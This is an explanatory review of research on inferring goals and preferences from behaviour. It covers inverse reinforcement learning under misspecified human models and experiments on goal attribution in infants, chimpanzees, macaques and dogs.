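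Suppose a person in the hall values the garden 0.01 more than the street. With beta at 1, they turn left 50.25% of the time. Someone who values the street 0.01 more turns left 49.75% of the time. The two people behave almost identically, but their rankings are opposite, so the distance between the rankings is 1. An error of half a percentage point in the assumed or recorded behaviour is enough to mistake one person for the other. Skalse and Abate prove that every behavioural model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward has this weakness. Excluding small rewards does not remove it, because large rewards can cancel out in their effect on behaviour and leave an equally weak preference.

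This example is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance doesn't measure how strongly a person holds their preferences, so reversing a barely noticeable one counts as a complete failure. But the same paper shows that errors in the discount factor can be just as damaging even when preferences are strong. If the learner's discount factor differs from the person's at all, the inferred reward function can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated one, because of potential shaping, as in the corridor. A mistake about where actions lead, however small, can do the same damage. Both mistakes are easy to make. Published estimates of how much people discount the future, for example, vary widely.

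### Conditions under which small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a warning of their own. They show that when actions can vary continuously, like the setting of a dial, any set of recorded actions could have come from a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model, but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. In their example, the person acts exactly as the model predicts unless they have one unusual preference, which makes settings in an extremely narrow band around the recorded one a billion times more likely. The band can be so narrow that the person still hardly ever chooses from it, so their overall behaviour barely changes. Someone who knew of this quirk would treat the recorded setting as strong evidence of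 the unusual preference, but the learner misses it.

Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. They prove that a condition called strong log-concavity prevents this:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between actual and assumed behaviour

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The condition requires that, under both the true and the assumed model, every action supports a single best estimate of the reward, and supports other estimates steadily less the further they are from it. The constant c measures how steeply this support falls. If the divergence is 0.01, the bound is 0.02 when c is 1, but 0.2 when c is 0.1. As an intuition, Hong and colleagues suggest that making chocolate more rewarding should never lead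 someone who already prefers it to vanilla to switch to vanilla. They also found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

Researchers tested the idea in small grid worlds, where each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Simulated people could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer waypoint. Some underestimated the risk of slipping and others cared too little about the future. The learner, which assumed neither mistake, misjudged how much the goal was worth, but small differences in behaviour led to small errors. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. The error shrank steadily as the researchers gradually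 replaced this assumption with a model trained on the players' moves.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward produces a large distance without changing what the person wants, and two weak but opposite preferences are close together. They also point out that the proof assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that nobody has established how often people's behaviour meets the log-concavity condition.

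The two sets of results are compatible. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and ask about the worst case. A navigation app that has to infer only how many minutes a driver would spend to avoid a toll is close to the situation Hong and colleagues studied, while a system that has to infer everything someone cares about is closer to the one that worries Skalse and Abate.

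Some common errors in the model are not small to begin with. In Steinhardt and Evans's example of the closed café, the learner overlooks what the person doesn't know. They also discuss long-term plans, such as studying every night to pass a test. Companies tend to have short records of many people rather than long records of one person, and a few evenings of studying look much the same whether the student wants to pass or enjoys studying.

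Long records bring a different problem, because small errors in the model add up. Suppose the student studies for 100 evenings in order to pass, and the learner's model gives each evening of study a probability of 0.90 if the student's reason is to pass and 0.95 if the student enjoys studying. One evening barely favours the wrong explanation, but 100 evenings favour it by more than 200 to 1.

### Learning people's mistakes from data

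A machine could try to learn a behavioural model instead of assuming one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that instead attributes the behaviour to a weakness for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

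Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the behavioural model. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Six of the twelve also chose their moves partly at random.

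Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers did not expect to succeed without assumptions. They assumed that each kind of person plans in the same way in similar grids, and then tried two further assumptions. In one version, they assumed that people are close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then fitted it to the data. In another, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids, so that it could learn the person's mistakes from those and use them to infer the rewards in the other 1,000. They scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward.

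| How the learner obtained its behavioural model | Share of possible reward earned, average over all simulated people | Accuracy in predicting a perfect planner's moves in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal behaviour | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned it from grids with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
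| Learned it together with the rewards, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row illustrates Christiano's point. Without the assumption that people are nearly optimal, the network predicted the perfect planner's moves better than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were the worst of any method's and almost worthless.

Both methods that learned people's mistakes with the help of a further assumption did better on average than assuming a fixed model. But they lost some reward by using a neural network. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning algorithm, the learner earned 98.1% of the possible reward after observing a perfect planner, compared with about 87% with the networks. The exact algorithm was brittle, though, and the learner earned only 8.7% with it when the person was Boltzmann-rational. Better networks could reduce the loss, but the methods would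 still need their starting assumption. Known rewards are a strong assumption too, because with real people somebody would first have to judge what they wanted in those 7,000 grids.

### Mistakes can reveal more than perfect choices

In the hall, occasional wrong turns showed how strongly the person preferred one corridor. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that systematic mistakes can be informative too, if the learner models them correctly. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so they couldn't have checked the inference against it.

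In a simulation by Chan and colleagues, a driver approaches two other cars, and a learner tries to infer which of four possible sets of preferences the driver has. A driver who plans well ahead merges between the cars whether or not they care much about speed, so the learner can infer almost nothing about their preferences from the manoeuvre. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake by leaving the road if they care a lot about speed, and merges if they care less. Watching the short-sighted driver gave the learner about half of the information needed to tell the four sets apart, while watching the far-sighted driver gave it less than 1%.

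The researchers also tested eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, an exaggerated sense of control and several forms of short-sightedness, in 20 small, randomly generated worlds. With enough data, seven of the eight revealed more about preferences than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength of the bias. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, in which people weigh losses differently from gains.

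The benefit disappears if the learner assumes the wrong kind of mistake. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its estimate of their preferences was sometimes less accurate than its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they never considered a larger one further away, and the learner concludes that they don't value the larger one much more.

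However, the model often only had to be roughly correct. A learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did a learner that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result on discount factors, but the learner in the random worlds had only 64 reward functions to choose from, and Chan and colleagues measured its average performance, not its worst case.

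### People who are still finding out what they like

All these methods assume that the person's way of choosing stays the same while the machine observes them. But someone new to a film service may watch a few comedies and documentaries before discovering that they like thrillers best. Their early choices are poor evidence of what they will turn out to enjoy, though not exactly mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) examines what a machine can infer in this situation if it sees which films the person watches but not how much they enjoy them.

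People who are still learning what they like can be modelled as no-regret learners or Boltzmann learners. A no-regret learner may choose badly at first, but their average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner applies the Boltzmann formula to their current estimates of how good each option is. These estimates approach the truth over time, but the learner keeps making some poor choices even after they know what they like.

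If the person is a no-regret learner, the machine can simply predict that the best film genre is the one the person chose last. The predictions improve as the person's choices improve, and the machine's total loss exceeds the person's by at most the loss from one bad first guess.

The machine cannot learn much more than that. Suppose thrillers are worth 10 to a viewer who tries every genre once and then watches only thrillers. Comedies may be worth 9 or 0 to this viewer, and the viewer's choices would be the same either way. An estimate of 4.5 would be off by 4.5 in both cases, however long the machine observes the viewer. This is no problem while thrillers are available, but when they run out, the machine has no basis for deciding whether to suggest a comedy.

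A Boltzmann learner keeps watching comedies occasionally, and how often they do shows how much they like them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a machine can recover the rewards by counting choices, because the misleading early choices matter less as the record grows. The machine must be given beta, and also the sum of all the rewards, because choices reveal only the differences between rewards.

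| What the machine tries to learn | From a no-regret learner | From a Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| How likely a Boltzmann-rational person with the true rewards would be to take each action | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward of every action | Impossible | Guaranteed |

The entries are the same whether the person repeats a single choice or does a task with many steps, but in the longer tasks the machine learns each action's long-run value instead of its immediate reward. "Guaranteed" means that the average error shrinks towards zero over time, and "impossible" means that no method can ensure this for every such learner. The conjectures are that some method keeps the total error from growing faster than the square root of the time spent watching.

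Both kinds of learner eventually find out what is good for them by their own standards. Many people do not, because the feedback that would correct them comes late or never, as with a smoker who believes cigarettes are harmless.

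## Experiments on how infants and young children interpret goals

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that anyone who infers goals from actions must assume something about how people act. Babies seem to infer goals before they can speak, so their assumptions are probably simple. One of the earliest appears to be that people take the easiest route to what they want. Even this is hard to establish, because the evidence is mostly how long babies look at things.

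### Measuring expectations by looking time

In the looking-time method, an infant sits on a parent's lap and repeatedly watches similar events until they lose interest. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* (Chuey, Asaba and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical rule for ending this phase. It ends after 14 trials, or sooner if the infant's total looking time over the latest three trials falls below half the total for the first three. The infant then sees two test events, each changing the original in a different way. Each test trial lasts until the infant looks away for about two seconds. If infants look longer at one test event than the other, researchers infer that the event they looked at longer broke an expectation.

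Longer looking by itself shows only that infants can tell the two events apart. They may look longer at an event because it surprises them, but also because it is newer or more fun to watch. The best designs therefore make the event meant to be surprising the more familiar one. Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, add that total looking time is so coarse a measure that it is hard to connect with any particular mental process.

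Samples are also small, and many babies don't finish. In one experiment, Hernik and Southgate (2012, *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*) kept the data of 32 infants and excluded 19 others, for reasons including fussiness, interference by parents and mistakes by the experimenter. Such exclusions can bias a result if researchers decide on them after seeing the data, so researchers in some later studies set their exclusion rules in advance.

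### Reaching for a toy or for a place

Woodward (1998) showed infants aged 6 and 9 months a person's hand reaching for one of two toys, for example a bear on the left with a ball on the right. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenter swapped the toys. The hand then reached either to the same place, which now held the ball, or to the other place for the bear. Infants looked longer when the hand reached for the ball, even though they had already seen that movement many times. They apparently understood the reach as aimed at the bear rather than at a position on the table.

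Five-month-olds showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The pattern disappeared when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy.

Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, review two decades of follow-ups to this design. These studies found the effect at around five months but gave mixed results for younger infants. Researchers also measure predictive gaze, which is where infants look before an action is complete. Applin and Kibbe (2019) describe an experiment in which 11-month-olds looked towards the expected toy before the hand reached for it.

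However, looking time and predictive gaze can disagree about the same baby. Daum and colleagues showed 24 nine-month-olds an animated fish that swam behind a disc and came out beside one of two toys. After the toys had changed places, the infants looked longer when the fish went to the new toy, as in Woodward's experiment. But while the fish was still hidden, their eyes did not go to where its usual toy now was. If they predicted anything, they predicted that the fish would return to its old place. In a second experiment, the two measures matched only in children over three. Daum and colleagues point out that infants can think about a completed action when looking time is measured, whereas predictive gaze requires them to respond quickly to partial information. A claim such as "nine-month-olds expect people to pursue the same object" is therefore supported by looking time but not by predictive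 gaze.

It is also unclear whether infants who expect another reach for the bear are attributing a goal or a preference. Several studies found no effect when only one toy was present at first and a second appeared later. One explanation was that the infants had never seen the person choose, so they did not know which toy the person would prefer. Hernik and Southgate doubted this, because infants who needed to see a choice first could predict very little in a world where new objects turn up all the time.

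Nine-month-olds watched a red block move repeatedly to the only object on the screen. For half of the infants, the block went around a wall that stood in its way. When a second object appeared, 12 of these 16 infants looked longer if the block went to the new object than if it went to the old one. The average looking times were 10.8 and 7.4 seconds. The other 16 infants had seen the block follow the same curved path with no wall, and only 7 of them looked longer when it went to the new object. The effect was also absent when the wall was too short to make the detour necessary. Infants can therefore expect an agent to keep pursuing a goal without any evidence of what it prefers, provided its first actions were a sensible way of reaching that goal.

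### Expecting people to take the short way

The wall mattered because of an assumption that Gergely and colleagues had tested in 12-month-olds in 1995. In these experiments, an agent, often just a shape with eyes, reaches its goal by going over or around an obstacle. The obstacle then disappears, and the agent either repeats its curved path or moves in a straight line that the infant has never seen it take. The main finding, as Liu (2022) summarises it, is that infants look longer at the familiar curved path, whereas an attraction to novelty would make them look longer at the straight one.

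Infants therefore seem to start with a model of behaviour close to the simplest one in inverse reinforcement learning, in which people take the best available action. Such a model allows inverse planning, which means inferring a goal by finding the one that would make the observed actions a sensible plan. For example, a detour around a wall makes sense if the agent wants what is behind it, but the same detour across an empty floor does not.

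The finding has held up well. Chuey and colleagues report that 20 six-month-olds in a laboratory looked for an average of 16.3 seconds at an unnecessarily high jump and 11.4 seconds at an efficient one. For 27 infants aged 6 to 13 months who watched at home over a video call, the averages were 19.7 and 14.1 seconds. *Better Together* (2024) reports a smaller difference in 14-month-olds, who looked for 10.3 seconds at an effortful action and 8.1 at an easy one. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025), Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues report that infants showed the same expectation in a control experiment, though the team includes Gergely Csibra, a co-author of the 1995 study. The evidence from predictive gaze is again less consistent. Daum and colleagues cite an adapted version of the task in which infants' predictions did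 not match their looking times.

### Effort as evidence of value

An observer who assumes efficiency can infer how much someone values an object, as well as which object they are after. In the coffee example, the three extra steps were strong evidence that the person preferred coffee. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants make this kind of inference.

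Their infants watched a cartoon circle that could jump over a barrier to reach one of two other characters. For the square, it jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one. For the triangle, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. Liu and colleagues describe the circle's decision with a simple formula:

utility = reward of reaching the target − cost of the action

Suppose the barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump, and the circle jumps only when the target is worth more to it than the effort. It must then value the square at between 1 and 2 units and the triangle at between 2 and 3. The circle had accepted and refused each target equally often, so an infant who only counted visits would have no reason to expect either choice. In the test, the circle went to one of the two targets, which were equally far away on flat ground, and infants looked longer when it chose the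 square.

| What the circle had to overcome | Infants | Looking time when it chose the target it had worked less for | Looking time when it chose the target it had worked more for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers of different heights | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps of different steepness | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps of different widths | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

A higher barrier also means a longer and faster jump, so the ramps controlled for distance and speed. The gaps ruled out that infants only noticed how high the circle climbed. All the jumps in an experiment took the same time. Liu and colleagues then compared several computational models and found that only a model combining general costs and rewards could account for both these results and earlier ones, including Woodward's.

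These experiments come closer than any of the other infant experiments to the preference inference that researchers want from machines. They show at most that infants infer which of the two targets the circle prefers, not how much more it values that target. The researchers fixed the sample sizes and analyses in advance, which makes the results more credible. But the differences are modest compared with the variation between infants, and the last two experiments used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. The same group ran all three experiments, and no other laboratory appears to have published a direct replication.

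Liu and colleagues also leave open what "cost" means to a ten-month-old. It could be the effort the circle feels or the physical force the movement needs. The infants could not yet jump or climb as the circle did, but they had lifted their arms and kept their balance against gravity, and had watched other people move. It was also unknown whether infants consider risk or mental effort.

### Recognising tastes that differ from one's own

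It is harder for children to recognise a preference that conflicts with their own than one they have no stake in, such as whether a circle prefers a square or a triangle. Children who assume that everyone wants what they want will get the conflicting preference wrong. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested this with 81 children aged 14 months and 78 aged 18 months, using bowls of crackers and raw broccoli. As expected, 93% of the children preferred the crackers.

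An experimenter tasted crackers and broccoli, showing delight at one and disgust at the other. For half of the children, her reactions matched their own tastes, and for the rest she acted as if she loved the broccoli and hated the crackers. She then held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

When she had liked the crackers, 72% of the younger children who responded gave her crackers, as did 76% of the older ones. Children who assumed she shared their own preference would have done the same, so this does not show that they understood hers. When she had liked the broccoli, 69% of the older children gave her broccoli, compared with 13% of the younger ones.

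These percentages exclude the children who gave her nothing, 68% of the 14-month-olds and 30% of the 18-month-olds. Only 8 younger and 26 older children responded when she liked broccoli, so the famous contrast is based on 34 children. Among the 18-month-olds, half of the responses from the younger half of the group (under about 18 months and 8 days) were wrong, compared with 8% from the older half.

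Repacholi and Gopnik consider whether the older children had only linked broccoli with the experimenter's smile and wanted to see her smile again. They reply that the younger children should then have done the same, and that children often laughed at her disgust and found it at least as entertaining as her smile. The first reply is not decisive, because older children may just be better at remembering which food went with the smile.

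*Learning to reason about desires* (Doan, Denison and colleagues, 2015) cites this experiment and two later papers as evidence of a change between 14 and 18 months. One of the later papers, *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas and colleagues, 2014), applies a mathematical model of preference inference to the experiment's original percentages. This shows that rational inference could produce the pattern, but it isn't an independent replication.

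### Helping someone who is stuck

A person can recognise what someone is trying to do without wanting to help, as when a neighbour sees a burglar trying to open a window. Liking people who help others is different from both, since it requires no effort on anyone's behalf. To give the experimenter broccoli, a child had to understand what the experimenter wanted and be willing to hand it over, so a child who gave nothing may have lacked either the understanding or the willingness.

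Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, published in *Science*, gave 24 children aged 18 months ten situations in which a man they had just met was having trouble. Each had a control that looked similar but in which nothing had gone wrong for him. The paper describes four of them in detail:

| Object | The man has a problem | Control |
|---|---|---|
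| Marker | He drops it by accident and cannot reach it | He throws it on the floor on purpose |
| Cabinet | He bumps into the closed doors while trying to put magazines inside | He bumps into the doors while trying to lift magazines on top |
| Book | It slips off as he tries to put it on a stack | He puts it next to the stack |
| Spoon in a box | It falls through a hole and he gropes for it, unaware of a flap in the side | He throws it into the box on purpose |

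Each child saw five of the problems and the controls for the other five, so each comparison was between two groups of 12 children. For the first ten seconds of a problem, the man looked only at the object. He then looked back and forth between the object and the child for ten seconds, and during the last ten he also named the difficulty, for example by saying "My marker!" He never asked for help and never rewarded or praised the children for helping.

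In six of the ten situations, the children did what the man needed significantly more often when he had a problem than in the control. In those six, they handed him the marker, a paper ball and a clothespin, put the book on the stack, opened the cabinet and got the spoon out through the flap. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of their helpful acts came within the first ten seconds, before he had looked at them or spoken.

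The controls rule out several simpler explanations. If the children just liked picking things up, opening doors or putting things back where they were, or wanted to see the man throw the marker again, they would have acted the same way whether or not he had a problem. A marker on the floor is a problem only if he did not mean to put it there, so the children must have been responding to something about what he was trying to do.

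The children could still have been responding to the man's visible struggle without thinking about his goal. A child may have learned at home that an outstretched hand means "give me that". This could explain why children handed him the marker, but it is a less convincing explanation for the spoon, which they retrieved by a route he had not tried. In the other four situations, which involved clips, a cap, a chair and a tool, the two groups did not differ significantly. With only 12 children in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

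Warneken and Tomasello also tested three chimpanzees raised by humans from birth, one aged three and two aged four and a half. A caretaker they knew well replaced the stranger, and each animal saw both the problems and the controls, on consecutive days. In five situations with an object out of reach, the chimpanzees had up to 13 chances to fetch it when the caretaker was reaching for it and up to 13 in the controls. When she was reaching, Alex fetched it 5 times, Annet 9 times and Alexandra 10 times. In the controls, Alexandra fetched it 3 times and the other two never did. The difference was statistically significant for each chimpanzee. The chimpanzees took 12.9 seconds on average and often held on to the object for a few seconds before giving it up.

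The chimpanzees did not help reliably with obstacles, wrong results or wrong methods. They also failed on two further problems that were easier to notice and allowed more time. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes both the goal and the remedy obvious, and that children and chimpanzees are both willing to help but differ in how well they can tell what help someone needs. This is plausible, but the chimpanzees may also have been less willing to do anything more complicated than fetching. People had previously rewarded them for handing over objects they were already holding, though not for fetching objects that were out of reach. The experiment tested only three chimpanzees, all raised by humans, so it shows that some chimpanzees can help by fetching objects, but not that most would.

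### Liking helpers and understanding help

In 2007, Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants in their first year preferred a character who had helped another climb a hill to one who had hindered it. The finding became influential, but attempts to repeat it gave mixed results. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues therefore organised a replication in 37 laboratories on five continents, reported in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis.

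Of the infants who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. Other infants saw characters push an inanimate object up or down the hill, and 55.85% of them chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance or from the other. If about half of the infants saw each version, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points, so the results are consistent with a slight preference for helpers but not a strong one.

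This is much better evidence than the original experiment, but it does not show that infants fail to understand the climber's goal. They may know the climber wants to reach the top and still not care who helped. It also does not contradict Warneken and Tomasello, who studied children about a year older and measured what the children did for someone else.

Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues asked whether children understand what makes an action helpful. They proposed that a helper aims to raise another agent's utility, for example by making something easier to reach. Three experiments, each with 24 infants aged 12 months, showed a yellow circle repeatedly going to a strawberry. The circle took a long route when alone, but a green square sometimes cleared a shorter path for it.

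In the first experiment, the square then opened a door to either a short path or a longer one. Infants looked for 17.8 seconds at the more helpful choice and 20.8 seconds at the less helpful one, a difference too small to be informative. In the second, the square removed either the obstacle in the circle's way or one that blocked nothing. Looking times were almost equal, at 16.4 and 15.9 seconds. The data were about nine times as likely if infants had no expectation as if they expected the square to help.

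In the third experiment, the square always cleared the way, but the circle sometimes made a pointless detour. Infants looked at the detour for 17.3 seconds and at the direct path for 10.0, which strongly suggests that they understood the circle's goal. But they did not seem to expect the square to make that goal easier to reach.

The same paper reports separate tests of 64 three-year-olds over video calls. Rocks blocked two gaps in a wall, and the children chose which rock to move to help a character reach an apple. With one apple, 59% chose the rock on the shorter path, and with an apple behind each gap, 45% did. Neither result was clearly different from chance. The children did somewhat better when they watched two characters move rocks and had to say which one had helped. They picked the one that had shortened the path 61% of the time when the other had done something irrelevant, which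 was barely above chance, and 64% of the time when the other had got in the way.

Moving either rock would have let the character reach an apple, so a child who chose the longer path was still being helpful. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues suggest that three-year-olds may count an action as help if it leaves someone better off than no help at all. This could reconcile their results with those of Warneken and Tomasello, whose problems mostly had one obvious solution, such as handing over a marker, so children could help without comparing how much effort different kinds of help would save.

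### Competing explanations of how infants read goals

Attention alone does not easily explain Woodward's evidence that infants attribute goals. If the hand had only drawn their attention to the bear, so that a reach for the ball looked new, an object the size of an arm should have had the same effect, but it did not. In a later review, Woodward adds that infants respond differently when an action is ambiguous, and that their response to new events depends on cues that the agent is alive or acting with a purpose. Attention and association remain good explanations of some other results. For example, the nine-month-olds who expected the fish at its old place may only have learned where it usually went.

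A second possibility is that infants expect efficient action without thinking about what the agent feels or believes. They can see the obstacle, the path and the outcome, and could work out from these which outcome the path serves. This explains why infants attribute goals to boxes and circles, and why Hernik and Southgate's wall made such a difference. It explains the broccoli experiment less well, because giving the experimenter either food takes the same effort.

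Repacholi and Gopnik argue that 18-month-olds understand wanting as an inner state, because the children used the experimenter's earlier reactions to interpret a request that did not indicate either food. Some evidence suggests that younger children take beliefs into account too. Chuey and colleagues describe a puppet show in which a bear always took the same toy from a box. After the toy moved to another box, two rabbits each opened one of the boxes for the bear. When the rabbits had seen the move, 17 of 22 fifteen-month-olds reached for the rabbit that opened the box with the toy. When the rabbits had not seen it, 19 of 24 reached for the rabbit that opened the old box, where a well-meaning rabbit would have expected the toy to be. This is hard to explain by efficiency alone. But the sample was small, and because the hill experiment failed to replicate, other findings about which helpers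 infants prefer need replicating too.

According to another account, infants understand actions by learning to perform them. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe an experiment in which three-month-olds, who can barely grasp anything, wore Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys. Afterwards, they expected another person to keep reaching for the same toy when it moved, as Woodward's older infants had. Infants without this practice did not, and watching someone else use the mittens did not help. Similarly, ten-month-olds understood the purpose of pulling a toy closer with a cane only after using one themselves. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, describes a parallel in everyday development, where infants strong enough to pull a blanket often fail to use it to get a toy lying on it, and younger infants also fail to understand that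 someone opening a box wants the toy inside.

Experience clearly helps, but it cannot be essential for every kind of goal reading. Infants attribute goals to shapes on a screen and to people making movements that no human body could make. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) reports that infants can also work out the goals of reaches they cannot yet perform. Supporters of the own-action account have often appealed to mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. Robson and Kuhlmeier note the objection that these cells do not respond to a mimed grasp without an object, so something else must already have established whether there is a goal.

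They also describe a combined account, supported by Hernik's co-author Southgate, in which infants first identify a goal from cues in the action and then use their own motor system to predict how the person will achieve it. On this view, practice should matter most when infants have to predict quickly. Daum and colleagues cite a study of 6- and 12-month-olds that fits this account. The infants' expectations depended more on experience when researchers measured them by predictive gaze than by how the infants' pupils widened afterwards.

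## Experiments on how apes, monkeys and dogs interpret goals

Infants cannot talk, but they hear people talk all day, often about what those people want. Experiments on other animals can show whether inferring goals depends on language. These experiments have been controversial since 1978 because an animal that seems to understand what a person wants may only have learned which human movements tend to come before food.

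### One chimpanzee and her photographs

Premack and Woodruff (1978) showed a 14-year-old chimpanzee called Sarah four videos of a person in a cage trying to get bananas. In one the bananas hung from the ceiling, and in another they lay outside the bars. The researchers froze each video before the person found a solution. A trainer then gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box, and left the room to avoid influencing her. Sarah chose the photograph of the solution in 21 of 24 trials.

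Premack and Woodruff proposed that the chimpanzee Sarah had a theory of mind, meaning that she attributed mental states such as purposes to the person in the videos. They could rule out that she had matched objects in the photographs to objects in the videos, because every scene contained the same objects. But Sarah had often climbed and reached for things herself, so she may have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the photograph that completed it. Or she may have picked what she would do in the person's place, which requires understanding what the person wants but not what the person knows. Her three mistakes fit this last explanation. They all came when the person had to take cement blocks out of a box before moving it, and a chimpanzee may be so strong that it sees no need to empty the box first.

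Later tests used less familiar problems, such as a locked cage that could be opened with a key. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, calls the evidence equivocal because Sarah may have associated keys with doors, and because she was only one animal and had received language training. Other early experiments went against the idea that chimpanzees understand others' goals. In one, chimpanzees showed no preference between a person who spilled their juice by accident and one who poured it out on purpose.

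### Unwilling or unable to give food

Failed actions can show whether an observer understands a person's goal or only notices the result, because when someone succeeds in opening a box, for example, the goal and the result are the same. In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues (2004) compared two reasons why a person might not hand over food. A man passed food to 12 zoo chimpanzees through a panel, but in some trials it never arrived. Sometimes he was unwilling, so he teased the chimpanzee with the food, ate it himself or just stared at it. At other times he was unable, because he dropped it or could not get it through the hole.

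The chimpanzees got nothing either way, so if they responded only to the outcome, they should have behaved the same in both cases. If they understood the man's goal, they had a reason to wait when he was clumsy, because he might succeed at the next attempt, but not when he was teasing.

The chimpanzees left sooner and begged more when the man was unwilling, but not every comparison was significant. In *Unwilling or unable?*, Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023) report that the chimpanzees begged more when he teased them than when the hole was blocked, but not significantly more than when he dropped the food. They left sooner when he teased them than when he dropped the food, but not significantly sooner than when the hole was blocked. In *Unwilling versus unable*, Behne, Carpenter and colleagues found a similar difference in infants aged 9, 12 and 18 months who were waiting for a toy, but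 not in six-month-olds.

In *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, Canteloup and Meunier (2017) tested 15 Tonkean macaques, an unusually tolerant species of monkey. In the unwilling trials, a woman repeatedly moved a raisin up to an open hole and pulled it back. In the unable trials, she made the same movements, but a shutter covered the hole. In a third version, she made the movements with a pebble while the raisin lay on the table.

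| Macaques' behaviour | Unwilling | Unable | Busy with a pebble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent trying to grasp what she held | 34.8% | 13.9% | 5.7% |
| Begging gestures per trial | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Time spent looking elsewhere | 32.1% | 46.8% | 45.5% |
| Time spent threatening her | 0.48% | 0.09% | 0.02% |

The woman moved the same way in every version, so the macaques could not have been responding to her movements alone. But a macaque with no idea of her intentions would grasp more at a raisin behind an open hole than at a raisin behind a shutter or at a pebble. Canteloup and Meunier acknowledge that the macaques may simply have learned that a barrier means no food. The threats look more like a response to teasing, but they took up only about a seventh of a second in a 30-second trial. The macaques also begged less when the woman was unwilling, whereas the chimpanzees had begged more.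 If a difference in either direction counts as understanding, the test is easy to pass. A 2015 experiment with a different design found no evidence that Tonkean macaques recognise goals.

Völter and colleagues guarded against this by publishing their predictions in advance. In their experiment, a woman offered sausage through a panel to 48 pet dogs in Vienna. She teased the dog, dropped the sausage so that it rolled back to her, or pushed it against a blocked hole. In an earlier experiment with dogs, the experimenter had said "ha-ha!" or "oops!", so the dogs could have responded to her voice. In this one, the woman stayed silent and kept a neutral face. Eight cameras filmed each dog, and software tracked its head and tail in three dimensions, so the results did not depend entirely on human observers.

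When the woman teased them, the dogs spent more time away from the panel than when she dropped the sausage. They also looked away more often, sat or lay down for longer, explored more of the room and visited their owners more. In a second experiment, 48 other dogs also spent more time away from the panel and more time sitting or lying down when teased. This replication makes the finding the most reliable of the unwilling-or-unable results in animals.

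It is less clear that the dogs were responding to the woman's intention. They spent even more time away when she tried to feed them through a blocked hole than when she teased them. This is consistent with understanding her goal, because an animal that understands goals should also care whether the person can achieve them, but it makes time away a poor measure of that understanding. Only sitting and lying down distinguished teasing from both kinds of failure.

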